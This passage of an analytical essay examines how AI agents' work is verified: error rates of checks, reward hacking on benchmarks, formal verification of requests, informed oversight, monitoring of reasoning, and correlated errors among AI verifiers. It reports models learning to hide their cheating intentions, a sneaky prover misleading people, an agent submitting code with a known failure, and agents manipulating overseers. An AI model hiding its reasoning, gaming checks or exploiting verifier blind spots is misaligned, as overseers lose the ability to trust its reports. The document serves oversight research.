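Suppose the agent has its own copy of the contractor's tests and writes up to ten scripts for each job. On four jobs in five it finds a correct script that passes, and on the rest it can write only wrong ones. The firm then gains about 21 per script with the check and 20 without it, so the check is worth almost nothing.

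This can happen even if the agent has no bad intentions. The firm causes the same problem itself if it keeps ordering new scripts until one passes. In the earlier example, that policy raised the firm's gain to 72 because four scripts in five were right. On a job so hard that only one script in a hundred is right, the first script to pass would be wrong 96% of the time.

The formula assumes that each candidate passes or fails independently of the others, which is rarely exactly true. If all ten candidates contain the same mistake and the contractor tests for it, all ten fail. But an agent that learns from each rejection may need fewer attempts than the formula predicts.

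Training repeats this selection many times, so it changes the agent's habits instead of picking out single scripts. Eliezer Yudkowsky bases his objection on this. People who can recognise a solution can train a system to produce one, but if their judgment is flawed, he argues, they will end up with a system that exploits the flaws.

A toy calculation shows how training against a check could first reduce mistakes and then increase them. Suppose 80% of a model's scripts are correct, and these pass the check 90% of the time. Another 19.8% contain ordinary mistakes and pass 20% of the time. The remaining 0.2% contain a kind of mistake that always passes. Each round of training makes each kind of script more common in proportion to how often it passes. After ten rounds, the ordinary mistakes have almost vanished and 99% of scripts are correct. After 57 rounds, only half are correct, and the rest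 contain the mistake that always passes.

The pass rate rises throughout, from 76% to 95%, so it does not reveal the growing share of flawed scripts. Flawed scripts come to dominate because the verifier wrongly rejects one correct script in ten and never rejects a flawed one. If α were zero, the flawed scripts would level off at about one in 400. When a verdict also serves as a training signal, false rejects therefore increase the share of flawed scripts as well as wasting good work.

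Leike accepts that people can over-optimise any stand-in for good research, but thinks that some will be useful for a while. The first ten rounds fit his view. It is hard to know when to stop, though. One way to find out is to keep a second check out of training and use it only to decide whether to keep the finished model. This is much safer than training on both checks, because training doesn't directly push the model towards passing the second one. But the second check still becomes less reliable with repeated use. If it passes a bad model one time in five, and the developer keeps retraining until a model passes, the chance that at least one of ten bad models gets through is 0.89, the same as for the ten bad scripts.

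The debate-training experiments in the previous section give some support to the general concern, since the formats in which a weakened judge stayed accurate also produced the more accurate models. A comment on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* makes the stronger claim that no publicly known method of training language models gives good reason to think they acquire goals about the world itself, rather than about the evidence of it that they receive. If that is correct, a model that behaves well whenever someone checks may still be aiming to pass the check.

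### Errors in automated tests

Automated tests are among the cheapest verifiers, and developers use them heavily to train and evaluate coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems in which tests decide whether a model's fix is correct. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The audited problems made up 27.6% of the set, so the flaw affects at least 16% of the benchmark. Because the audit concentrated on failures, it was much better suited to finding tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept incorrect ones.

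These false rejects also differ from the contractor's α of 0.1 because a flawed test rejects the same correct solution every time. Trying again doesn't help, but knowing what the test expects does. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that has memorised the expected answer can pass where a good programmer would fail.

False accepts can change a measurement even more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting a cheated pass as a success rather than a failure raises the estimate. METR did not consider the figures robust.

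Some passes are hard to classify even after a close look. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task requiring a fast program to analyse small tables of numbers, with a stated accuracy condition. An AI agent wrote one that earned full marks but breaks the condition on some tables whose numbers differ enormously in size. The benchmark's accuracy tests used only one table of each size, and its speed test didn't check the answers. The paper calls this reward hacking. "Bug" might be a fairer word, because the program solves ordinary cases and the failing table contains numbers around 10^23. But the agent's own later test had revealed a failure of this kind, and the agent submitted the program without fixing it.

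### Turning a request into obligations

A requestor can narrow these gaps by writing down what a finished job must satisfy, in a form that a program can check. Wentworth doubts that this saves much work, because stating exactly what a program should do can take as much work as writing it. AI may reduce that work. Martin Kleppmann predicts that it will make formal verification mainstream, partly because language models make the notoriously difficult tools easier to use (linked in Willison, 2025). If a model writes the specification, however, someone still has to judge whether it describes what the requestor wants.

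*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break a request into small questions of fact and then a theorem prover to combine the answers. In its example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent meets the budget with a $450 flight and a $300 hotel, but the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on the 15th, so the prover rejects the trip. The agent's explanations don't directly influence this verdict, because the prover receives only the extracted facts.

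Zhou and colleagues compared this method, across seven AI agents and three benchmarks, with a language model that simply read the record and gave its opinion. FormalJudge was more accurate by an average of about 16 percentage points on a test of safe behaviour, 9 on everyday bookings and 28 on detecting fabricated results. A small judge using the method detected deception by a model about ten times its size more than 90% of the time.

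These accuracy figures measure agreement with a panel of three leading AI models, whose majority vote over several rounds served as the correct answer in each case. One of the three was also the judge in the main comparison, and the panel may have misread a request in the same way as the judge.

It is also unclear how much the theorem prover contributes. Zhou and colleagues argue that a formal proof covers all possible inputs, while an ordinary program checks only particular cases. But a finished trip is a particular case, and a one-line program could also check that the 15th comes before the 16th. For one of the booking agents, the method beat a judge that could write ordinary programs by only about two points. Much of the benefit may come from asking small, separate questions. They report that most of the remaining errors arise when the language model breaks up the request or extracts the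 facts, and the proof does not cover those steps.

Zhou and colleagues also gave the agents the formal constraints they had violated and let them try again. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 70.7% safe to 99.8% in three rounds, and a small Qwen model went from 30.8% to 49.4%. Retrying this way is useful if the constraints are right. But it is also selection against the verifier, because the agent rewrites its work to fit a criterion it can read, and the extra rounds don't protect needs that the criterion omits.

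The system that Sun and colleagues built does more to make the criterion itself reliable:

1. A language model reads the task and information about the starting state, but not the agent's work, and lists the obligations that a finished job must meet. The agent therefore can't redefine the task as passing whatever tests it happened to have.
2. Another model attacks the list. It looks for a result that meets every obligation but fails the task, and for a result that does the task but breaks an obligation. A gap of the first sort would raise β, and a gap of the second would raise α.
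3. Other models propose, run and review a check for each obligation. The agent's own log can't settle an obligation that concerns the files it delivered.
4. An ordinary program works out the verdict. No model can award a pass, and a check that crashes never counts towards one.

Sun and colleagues tested the verifier on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which AI agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They had five recorded attempts at each of 89 tasks. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed, the verifier had to pick one that had passed. It succeeded on 30, while a verifier that used the same model to score the written records succeeded on 24. Part of the difference may come from the marking, which counted a tie for first place as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed. This favours a verifier with few possible verdicts over one with finely graded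 scores, because it produces more ties.

The six failures match the gaps described above quite well. In two, the verifier accepted bad work because it compared the result with something the agent had produced. In one of these, a database repair, it checked the contents against the agent's own repaired database. The contractor would make the same mistake if he compared the trial copy with the agent's export instead of the firm's original records. In two more, the verifier read a clause of the task too literally and rejected the only good attempt. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check. A stronger model corrected some errors about where to find evidence, but in the cases Sun and colleagues re-examined, it still accepted the repaired database and read one task too literally.

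In a second experiment, the agent received the verifier's objections while it worked, and each benchmark's own criterion decided the final score. The same agent solved more tasks with the verifier than without it:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym, a subset | 50 | 37 | 45 |

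This is better evidence than a rise in the verifier's own pass rate, because an agent that had only learned to satisfy the verifier wouldn't have scored higher on someone else's tests. But the agent attempted each task only once under each condition, and the verifier made the work take about ten times as long. An agent that spent the extra time on more attempts might also have improved, and Sun and colleagues say that future comparisons should use equal amounts of computing.

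The time verification took also bears on the claim that judging takes less effort than doing. Generating one of these attempts took about three minutes and cost two cents, while verifying one took tens of minutes.

Obligations help the firm if they catch needs that the request left out. A model with access to the existing database may detect the field the firm forgot to mention. If this led the contractor to reject half of the scripts that drop the field, the firm's gain would rise from about 41 to 46, so it could pay about 5 more for each check. But if over-literal obligations also raised α from 0.1 to 0.2, the gain would fall to 39, which is less than the firm would gain without obligations.

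## How much the parties can tell one another

The firm that forgot to mention a database field could have avoided the loss by adding one sentence to its request. But nobody can put everything they want into a request, and the parties' other messages are limited too. Bandwidth is the amount of information that can pass between two parties, measured in bits or by how much a person can read in the time available. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

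### The limits of the four channels

The requestor will spend only so many words and so much time on a request, and even one that seems exact can leave a lot open. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people use an AI agent to work out how much a family would save over four visits by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ticket prices changed from day to day. The three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and only two of the twelve participants noticed.

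The agent can ask about such things, and participants liked being asked. The forgotten field lowered the firm's gain from 55 to 41, so the firm could afford to answer up to 14 questions per script, at a cost of 1 each, if they always revealed the omission. But the agent has to know which questions to ask. People also change their minds once they see a result, so questions at the start can't reveal everything they will want. Some participants, for example, added dishes to a restaurant order after seeing the menu.

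The requestor can convey the criterion briefly only if the verifier already understands most of it. Suppose scripts differ in 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether they keep the notes field, so that there are 2^20, or about a million, kinds of script. If the firm's opinion of each kind followed no pattern, it would have to send the contractor about a million separate opinions. In practice it tells him that every record has to match, and he works out the rest from experience.

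The verifier can use only as much of the agent's evidence as it can read. Suppose the log of the trial run is 200 pages long and the fault in a wrong script appears on only one of them. If the contractor reads everything, β is 0.2 as before. If he has time to read only 50 pages, chosen at random, he catches 20% of the wrong scripts instead of 80%. With α still at 0.1, the firm then gains 19 per script, slightly less than with no check. If the agent chooses the 50 pages and leaves out the bad one, the contractor catches nothing and the gain falls to 7. If the agent honestly pointed him to the right page, the gain would return to 55. A probabilistically checkable proof avoids the reading limit because it is encoded so that the verifier can check it by reading only a few random places. Guan and colleagues use rewinding to stop the prover from changing such a proof between questions, but their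 method works only for certain computations.

The verdict carries the least information. If a script has a 20% chance of being wrong, there are 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether it is, and at the contractor's error rates a verdict removes only about 0.28 bits on average. That is enough to help the firm decide whether to run the script, but it gives little help to an agent that has to repair one.

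### Questions and rejections

Suppose a request has 2^20 equally likely meanings. If the agent can ask yes-or-no questions, it can choose each question so that the answer rules out half of the remaining meanings. Twenty answers then leave only one.

Now suppose the agent can only submit scripts to a faultless verifier, and that each script fits just one meaning. Each rejection rules out one of about a million meanings, so the agent needs about half a million attempts on average and about a million in the worst case. At 5 per check, the average cost of checking is 2.6 million, for a script worth 100.

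In both cases each reply has only two possible values, but the agent can predict the rejections. Its first script is almost certain to fail, so the agent learns only about 0.00002 bits from hearing that it failed.

The agent usually learns more from a real rejection, because a script that is wrong in one respect may be right in others. Suppose the million meanings come from 20 separate yes-or-no choices. If the verdict included the number of correct choices, the agent could change one choice at a time and finish after about 20 more attempts. If the verdict listed the wrong choices, the agent could correct them all in its second script. But more detailed verdicts also help an agent fit a faulty criterion, as with FormalJudge's retries.

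### How much communication agreement requires

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how many bits people and AI systems must exchange before they agree on what is good. His model has N parties and M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The parties start with different beliefs and private information, and update their beliefs as messages arrive. They agree when, for each objective, any two parties' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

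Nayebi makes the conditions as favourable as he can. All parties reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power, messages arrive intact, and nobody lies. If agreement is expensive even then, he argues, it can only be harder in practice. He proves three lower bounds, in which ν measures how far the parties' initial beliefs are from a common starting point:

| Kind of communication | Bits needed, at least in proportion to |
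|---|---|
| Any | MN² log(1/ε) |
| The parties' final beliefs must be close relative to ν | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) |
| The parties first build common starting beliefs, and each bit shifts likelihoods by a limited factor | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The logarithm appears because reporting a score to within 0.01 means choosing among roughly 100 values, which takes about seven bits. N is squared because of the number of pairs of parties that have to agree. If a requestor needs each AI system to agree with her but not with the other systems, N may not need to be squared.

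These worst-case results show that some objectives and initial beliefs, but not necessarily all, require this much communication. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, but this holds only if there is an enormous number of values that can't be derived from one another. At seven bits each, and ignoring constant factors, a thousand objectives need 7,000 bits, less than a kilobyte. A person answering one yes-or-no question every five seconds could provide those bits in about ten hours. A million objectives would take about five working years. Nayebi's extreme case has a separate objective for every state of the world, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

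The third bound is more worrying when D is large. With a million states and ν = 0.1, the parties need to exchange about 100,000 bits for each objective, even before they agree on the scores. If they start with the same beliefs, ν is zero and this term vanishes. An AI system trained on a lot of human writing has already received many of the bits that a requestor would otherwise have to supply.

Nayebi also shows that agreement is always possible in his model. The parties need at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, and the same bound holds even if each message can only be "high", "medium" or "low".

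With limited computing power, the parties have to estimate one another's beliefs from samples, and the guaranteed time becomes exponential in D. For one easy case with two parties, Nayebi's upper limit on the steps his protocol might need is far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, but this doesn't show that every protocol would take so long. His lower bound for this setting rests on the number of samples needed to detect a rare disagreement. If a dangerous state turns up once in a million samples, the parties need about a million samples to notice that they disagree about it.

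From this he concludes that reward hacking, scoring well without doing what was intended, is "globally inevitable". This conclusion is stronger than his proof, which covers only worst cases and, for parties with limited computing power, only protocols that learn by this kind of sampling. Such a rare state also barely changes an average score, so missing it matters only if the harm there is very large.

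His ways around the bounds are sensible even if one doubts the word "inevitable". He recommends choosing a small set of objectives that people can agree on, revealing further ones as they become relevant, and concentrating checks on the states where mistakes would be dangerous. One candidate for a small set is corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down. The firm already has a small set of objectives, because it needs only a few things from a script, and its trouble came from forgetting to mention one of them.

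### When the agent knows what is wrong

In Nayebi's model, the parties tell one another the truth. Paul Christiano posed a harder problem, informed oversight, in which the agent may know why its output is bad, the verifier can't see the reason, and the agent gains by keeping quiet.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, formalises the problem. The agent produces an output y whose true value is U(y), and the verifier gives it a reward B(y). If B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as the agent could make, the agent earns the most by doing its best work. If the agent knows something about y that the verifier doesn't, it may earn more by doing something other than its best work. This can happen even when the verifier is more intelligent, because the agent may have had thoughts while producing y that the verifier never had.

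Plagiarism is hard to check. Suppose a publisher orders an original story, and the agent copies one from a library of 2^20 books. A verifier who spent a minute on each book would need two years of nonstop work to check them all. The agent could identify the source in 20 bits by giving the book's catalogue number, but it has no reason to. An honest agent would also struggle to prove that its story is original, because it would have to show that none of the books contains it.

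Some gaps in knowledge are easier to close than others. In one of Arbital's examples, the agent fills in part of a Sudoku grid that has many solutions, and the verifier can't tell whether the grid can be completed. The agent can prove that it can by showing the rest of its solution. In another example, the verifier wants cat pictures with no hidden messages in them. A comment on the page points out that it may be easy to prove a picture bad but not to prove it good, as with security holes in a program. The verifier therefore needs the agent to supply arguments against its own work.

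Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* considers a proposal to elicit those arguments by rewarding the agent for the verifier's evaluation plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. But a good explanation can lower the evaluation. If admitting to plagiarism lowers the agent's evaluation by 50 and adds 10 for informativeness, the agent will say nothing. The comment on Arbital's page raises another difficulty: an agent that chooses its own output may choose one because there is a lot to explain about it.

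*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* starts from Jeremy Bentham's rule that a punishment must be heavier the less certain it is. Suppose the verifier checks whether a story was copied by comparing it with 1,000 books picked at random, which gives it about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the source. A penalty somewhat more than a thousand times the gain from copying would make copying a loss on average. A human author couldn't pay such a fine, but designers can set any penalty they like in training.

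The scheme requires false alarms to be much rarer than detections. If the verifier wrongly accused honest agents once in 2,000 stories, those agents would lose about half as much on average as plagiarists. A system that learns by trial and error might also produce thousands of copied stories without being penalised.

### Showing the verifier the agent's reasoning

A more direct remedy is to show the verifier how the agent arrived at its output. If the agent's notes identify the novel it took the plot from, the verifier can check that book instead of doing the two-year search. With access to all of the agent's reasoning, the verifier could in principle judge the story as well as the agent can.

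The verifier would first have to understand that reasoning. According to Arbital, this requires assumptions about the agent's mental architecture, and a method with weaker assumptions would be better. These assumptions may still be hard to meet even for the many current language models that write out reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. A model can reproduce a passage from its training data without writing that it is copying, and it may have no record of where the passage came from.

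The agent must also keep reasoning openly once the verifier's judgment affects its training. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) by having one AI model read the reasoning of another that was learning to write code. This caught more cheating than watching the actions alone. But when they penalised the model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to hide its intentions and often kept cheating. So a verifier may learn more from the agent's reasoning if nobody trains the agent on the verifier's reaction to it.

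### Restricting what the verifier reads

Giving the verifier more to read also gives the agent more chances to manipulate it. An agent might write in its log that the security team has already approved the script. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that causes someone to stop behaving cooperatively. Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) gives blackmail and misleading philosophical arguments as possible examples.

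Christiano's broader plan was to build a strong overseer (here, the verifier) out of many weaker ones. An overseer splits a hard question into parts, hands them to copies of itself and combines the answers. If an attack succeeds on one copy, that copy can pass it on to the others. Christiano therefore proposed splitting questions into pieces so simple that none could contain an attack.

Saunders calls this low-bandwidth oversight. The overseer can receive only messages from a fixed, limited set, so its designers can check in advance how it reacts to them. Ten bits allow 1,024 possible messages, which a person spending five minutes on each could check in about 85 hours. A hundred bits allow about 10^30, which would take a computer checking a billion per second about 40 trillion years. Christiano guessed that a set of 10^8 messages would probably be safe and one of 10^30 probably wouldn't.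 Saunders converts these sizes to messages of two and seven arbitrary words, respectively, from a vocabulary of 10,000.

The limit has to apply to everything the overseer remembers. Ten messages of 10 bits each add up to 100 bits, so together they could mislead an overseer that remembers all ten, even if each is harmless on its own.

A high-bandwidth overseer reads whatever they can in the time allowed, which Saunders puts at between 15 minutes and a day. They can use common sense and knowledge they couldn't put into words. A low-bandwidth overseer, who receives only small messages, loses much of that. Christiano accepted that an overseer who saw only small pieces of a text would translate it less well. Saunders adds that if the set of possible messages is small enough, one could record the overseer's response to each and replace the overseer with a lookup table. Such overseers could therefore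 do together only the tasks that copies of the table could do.

Splitting up some tasks may work better than one would expect. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagreed about what an image showed. One debater might say that it was a cat because it had pointed ears, then defend that claim with simpler ones about lines and angles, until the dispute came down to a single pixel that the judge could look at. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily. Three rounds are not much evidence, and this way of recognising a cat is very different from a person's.

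For the firm, a narrow channel might consist of ten pass-or-fail test results, with a decision fixed in advance for each of the 1,024 combinations. The contractor would then miss anything odd that no test covered. Suppose this raises β from 0.2 to 0.6, which lowers the firm's gain from 55 to 31. If the contractor reads everything instead, an agent that successfully manipulates him can get any wrong script accepted. With α the same in both cases, the narrow channel is better only if the agent would successfully manipulate him on more than half of the wrong scripts.

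### What people notice when they read

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with twelve participants, of how well people check the work of a web-browsing AI agent. The agent displayed its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, people used the agent on set tasks, including the aquarium question. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at that question were wrong. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, believed a log that listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed two.

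The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions, another was a written answer with links to evidence, and the third listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. The last column below applies the participants' accuracy to the firm's scripts, counting every incorrect response as a wrong verdict:

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong outputs | Accuracy on correct outputs | Time per task | Firm's gain |
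|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds | 32 |
| Answer with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds | 33 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds | 54 |

These differences are only suggestive, because each design had its own three tasks. The participants' explanations are more revealing, since those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right page without showing that it misread the price there. The list of requirements can also mislead, because the researchers prepared the summaries by hand and marked a requirement as met if the agent's record listed it as met, even when it wasn't.

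For the third study they built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy rose by 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate improvement. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. An interface like this would save the firm money on fees, but the firm couldn't rely on the contractor's confidence to decide which scripts to check again.

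### Training agents to write checkable answers

Developers can train the agent to write answers that are easier to check, instead of redesigning the display. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They had found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to follow. People with little time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging the heavily trained model's solutions as when judging a less trained model's.

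They trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a larger model to play two roles. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. The verifier became harder to fool, and people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although nobody had trained the provers on human judgments. The helpful prover was somewhat less accurate than a model trained only to be correct.

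People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the training taught that prover to mislead people while teaching the other to explain itself. The method needs problems with known answers, since otherwise nobody could tell which solutions to reward in each role.

The debate-training experiments of 2026 continued this line of work by having an opponent point out flaws to a weak judge. Other researchers studied the reasoning behind the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and institutes argued that written reasoning gives overseers a useful but fragile view of what a model intends. They urged developers to consider how training choices might make that reasoning less informative. An answer written for a reader can be clear and still omit what the reader most needs to know, but the agent's untrained working notes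 may contain it.

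## When verifier and agent make the same mistakes

Suppose the firm's old records write dates with the day first, so 03/04 means 3 April. The agent reads it as 4 March and writes a script that records the wrong birthday for thousands of customers. The contractor reads every line and has nothing to gain from either verdict, but he passes the script because he also reads 03/04 as 4 March.

A verifier can have interests independent of the agent's without having independent errors. Two events are statistically independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other, so a verifier's errors are independent of the agent's if it is as likely to misjudge a correct script as a wrong one. A rival who wants to embarrass the agent may still miss all the same mistakes. Independent errors don't guarantee independent interests either, since an inspector who sees every fault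 may take bribes to overlook them.

### How often both are wrong

If the agent errs with probability p and the verifier with probability q, the probability that both err on the same case is

pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

Here p is the agent's error rate, whereas in the earlier formula it was the success rate. The error correlation, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both parties err on exactly the same cases, which is possible only if their error rates are equal. If each errs on 10% of cases, they err together on 1% of cases when ρ is 0 and on 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. At the higher correlation, the verifier misjudges 55% of the cases the agent gets wrong, even though it is right on 90% of all cases.

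In the firm's case, suppose that half of the agent's wrong scripts contain mistakes like the misread dates, which the contractor never notices. He still misses 20% of the other half, so β on this agent's scripts is 0.6 instead of 0.2. With α unchanged at 0.1, he errs on one script in five, as often as the agent does, and ρ is 0.5. The higher β again lowers the firm's gain from 55 per script to 31, which is still more than the 20 it gains without a check. The probability that an accepted script is correct falls from 0.95 to 0.86.

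A positive ρ may mean only that wrong scripts are harder to judge, whoever wrote them, and not that the verifier and agent share a misconception. Even at a β of 0.2, ρ is about 0.12, because the contractor is twice as likely to err on a wrong script as on a correct one.

### Planted errors and the agent's own errors

The firm could easily believe that β is still 0.2. A common way to measure it is to plant known errors in good scripts and count how many the verifier misses. Someone might delete a table or swap two columns, and the contractor would catch 80% of such faults. But nobody would plant a misread date without first realising that the dates could be misread.

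*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) treats the false-accept rate as varying from one error to the next. The requestor needs to know how it varies over the errors that its own agent makes, and planted errors are a different sample. They can also overstate the rate if the person planting them chooses unusually subtle ones.

To measure β on the agent's own errors, the firm has to find some of them with a better check than the contractor's. It might run 100 scripts on a copy of the database and compare the results in detail with the old system's. If 20 are wrong and the contractor had passed 12 of them, the estimate of β is 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.11, which is precise enough to rule out 0.2. But if the better check also misses misread dates, the scripts with that error will count as correct and the estimate of β will again be too low.

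### What more verifiers add

The firm might hire a second contractor and accept only scripts that both pass. The table compares some options, assuming that all planted errors are of the kind the first contractor can notice, and that false rejects and ordinary oversights are independent. The weaker contractor misses 40% of errors of every kind.

| Verifier | Planted errors missed | Agent's own errors missed | Correct scripts rejected | Firm's gain |
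|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contractor | 20% | 60% | 10% | 31 |
| Two with the same blind spots | 4% | 52% | 19% | 24 |
| One weaker contractor without them | 40% | 40% | 10% | 43 |
| One of each | 8% | 24% | 19% | 40 |

A second contractor like the first adds little on the agent's own errors, because most of the wrong scripts that reach him have misread dates, which he passes too. Tests on planted errors would still make him look like an excellent investment. No number of such contractors can lower β below 0.5, and each rejects a tenth of the good scripts that reach him. If the firm hired ten, an accepted script would be correct with probability only 0.74.

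Han proves general versions of both results: a blind spot shared by all the verifiers caps reliability, and extra checks can eventually make accepted answers less reliable. In one worked case, half of the answers are wrong at the start, each check misses 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.2% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With the correlation, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. Han's supporting data are synthetic, so they show how large the error from assuming independence could be, not how large it usually is.

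Analyses of training also often assume that a grader's errors are independent of one another. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) lists four such analyses. But a grader that misreads one attempt at a problem may well misread every attempt in the same way.

Verifiers can also vote. Suppose there are k votes and every pair has correlation ρ. Their average varies as much as the average of

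k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Ten votes with a correlation of 0.5 therefore carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. A hundred carry as much as 1.98, and no number can exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.

The formula assumes that all votes are equally reliable, count equally, and are equally correlated with each other. It also describes how much the average of the votes varies, which doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Two panels with the same number of effective votes can differ in accuracy if one has better judges.

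### Programs written separately

In the late 1970s, engineers proposed having several teams write the same program from one specification, so that their errors would be independent. The programs would then vote on each output. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its wing flaps, and the controls disconnected if the programs disagreed for too long. This protects against a fault unless both programs have it.

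Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of the idea, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

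If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, three points in a line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer allowed for only one of these. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

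Knight and Leveson concluded that using several programs might still help, but less than it would if the programs failed independently, and that their result might not carry over to other problems.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models. The agents attempted 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many took the same shortcut when finding the smallest circle enclosing three points. They used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

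Using a different agent system didn't help much. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

Voting still reduced errors. A single program failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 times across all possible groups of three. But one program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting works well when only one program in a group is bad, but it can't remove a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

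Experiments like these can reveal dependence, but they can't establish independence when failures are very rare. If two programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a trillion runs, and testing that would take trillions of runs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that neither experiments nor informal arguments justify assuming independence in life-critical software.

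### Shared errors in language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the leaderboard covering 71 models and 42% of the time on the one covering 349. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time, respectively. Any mistakes in the answer key would exaggerate the agreement, because good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together.

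This agreement matters for a verifier that checks an answer by working out its own, because it accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Suppose the verifier also gets half of the questions the agent gets wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, β is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If they matched only as often as randomly chosen wrong answers, β would be 0.17.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but by only two to eight percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A developer who picks a stronger model to check a strong agent may therefore get a verifier whose remaining errors are more similar to the agent's. Kim and colleagues advise measuring a judge's errors against known answers, separately for each model it judges.

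Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure of similarity that corrects for chance agreement. They also had nine models judge answers from a range of models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%. Goel and colleagues note that this doesn't prove similarity caused the higher marks, since nobody had made a model less similar without changing its abilities.

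In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the voting formula to nine models, from seven families, that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a method that doesn't assume equal correlations gave nearly the same result. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

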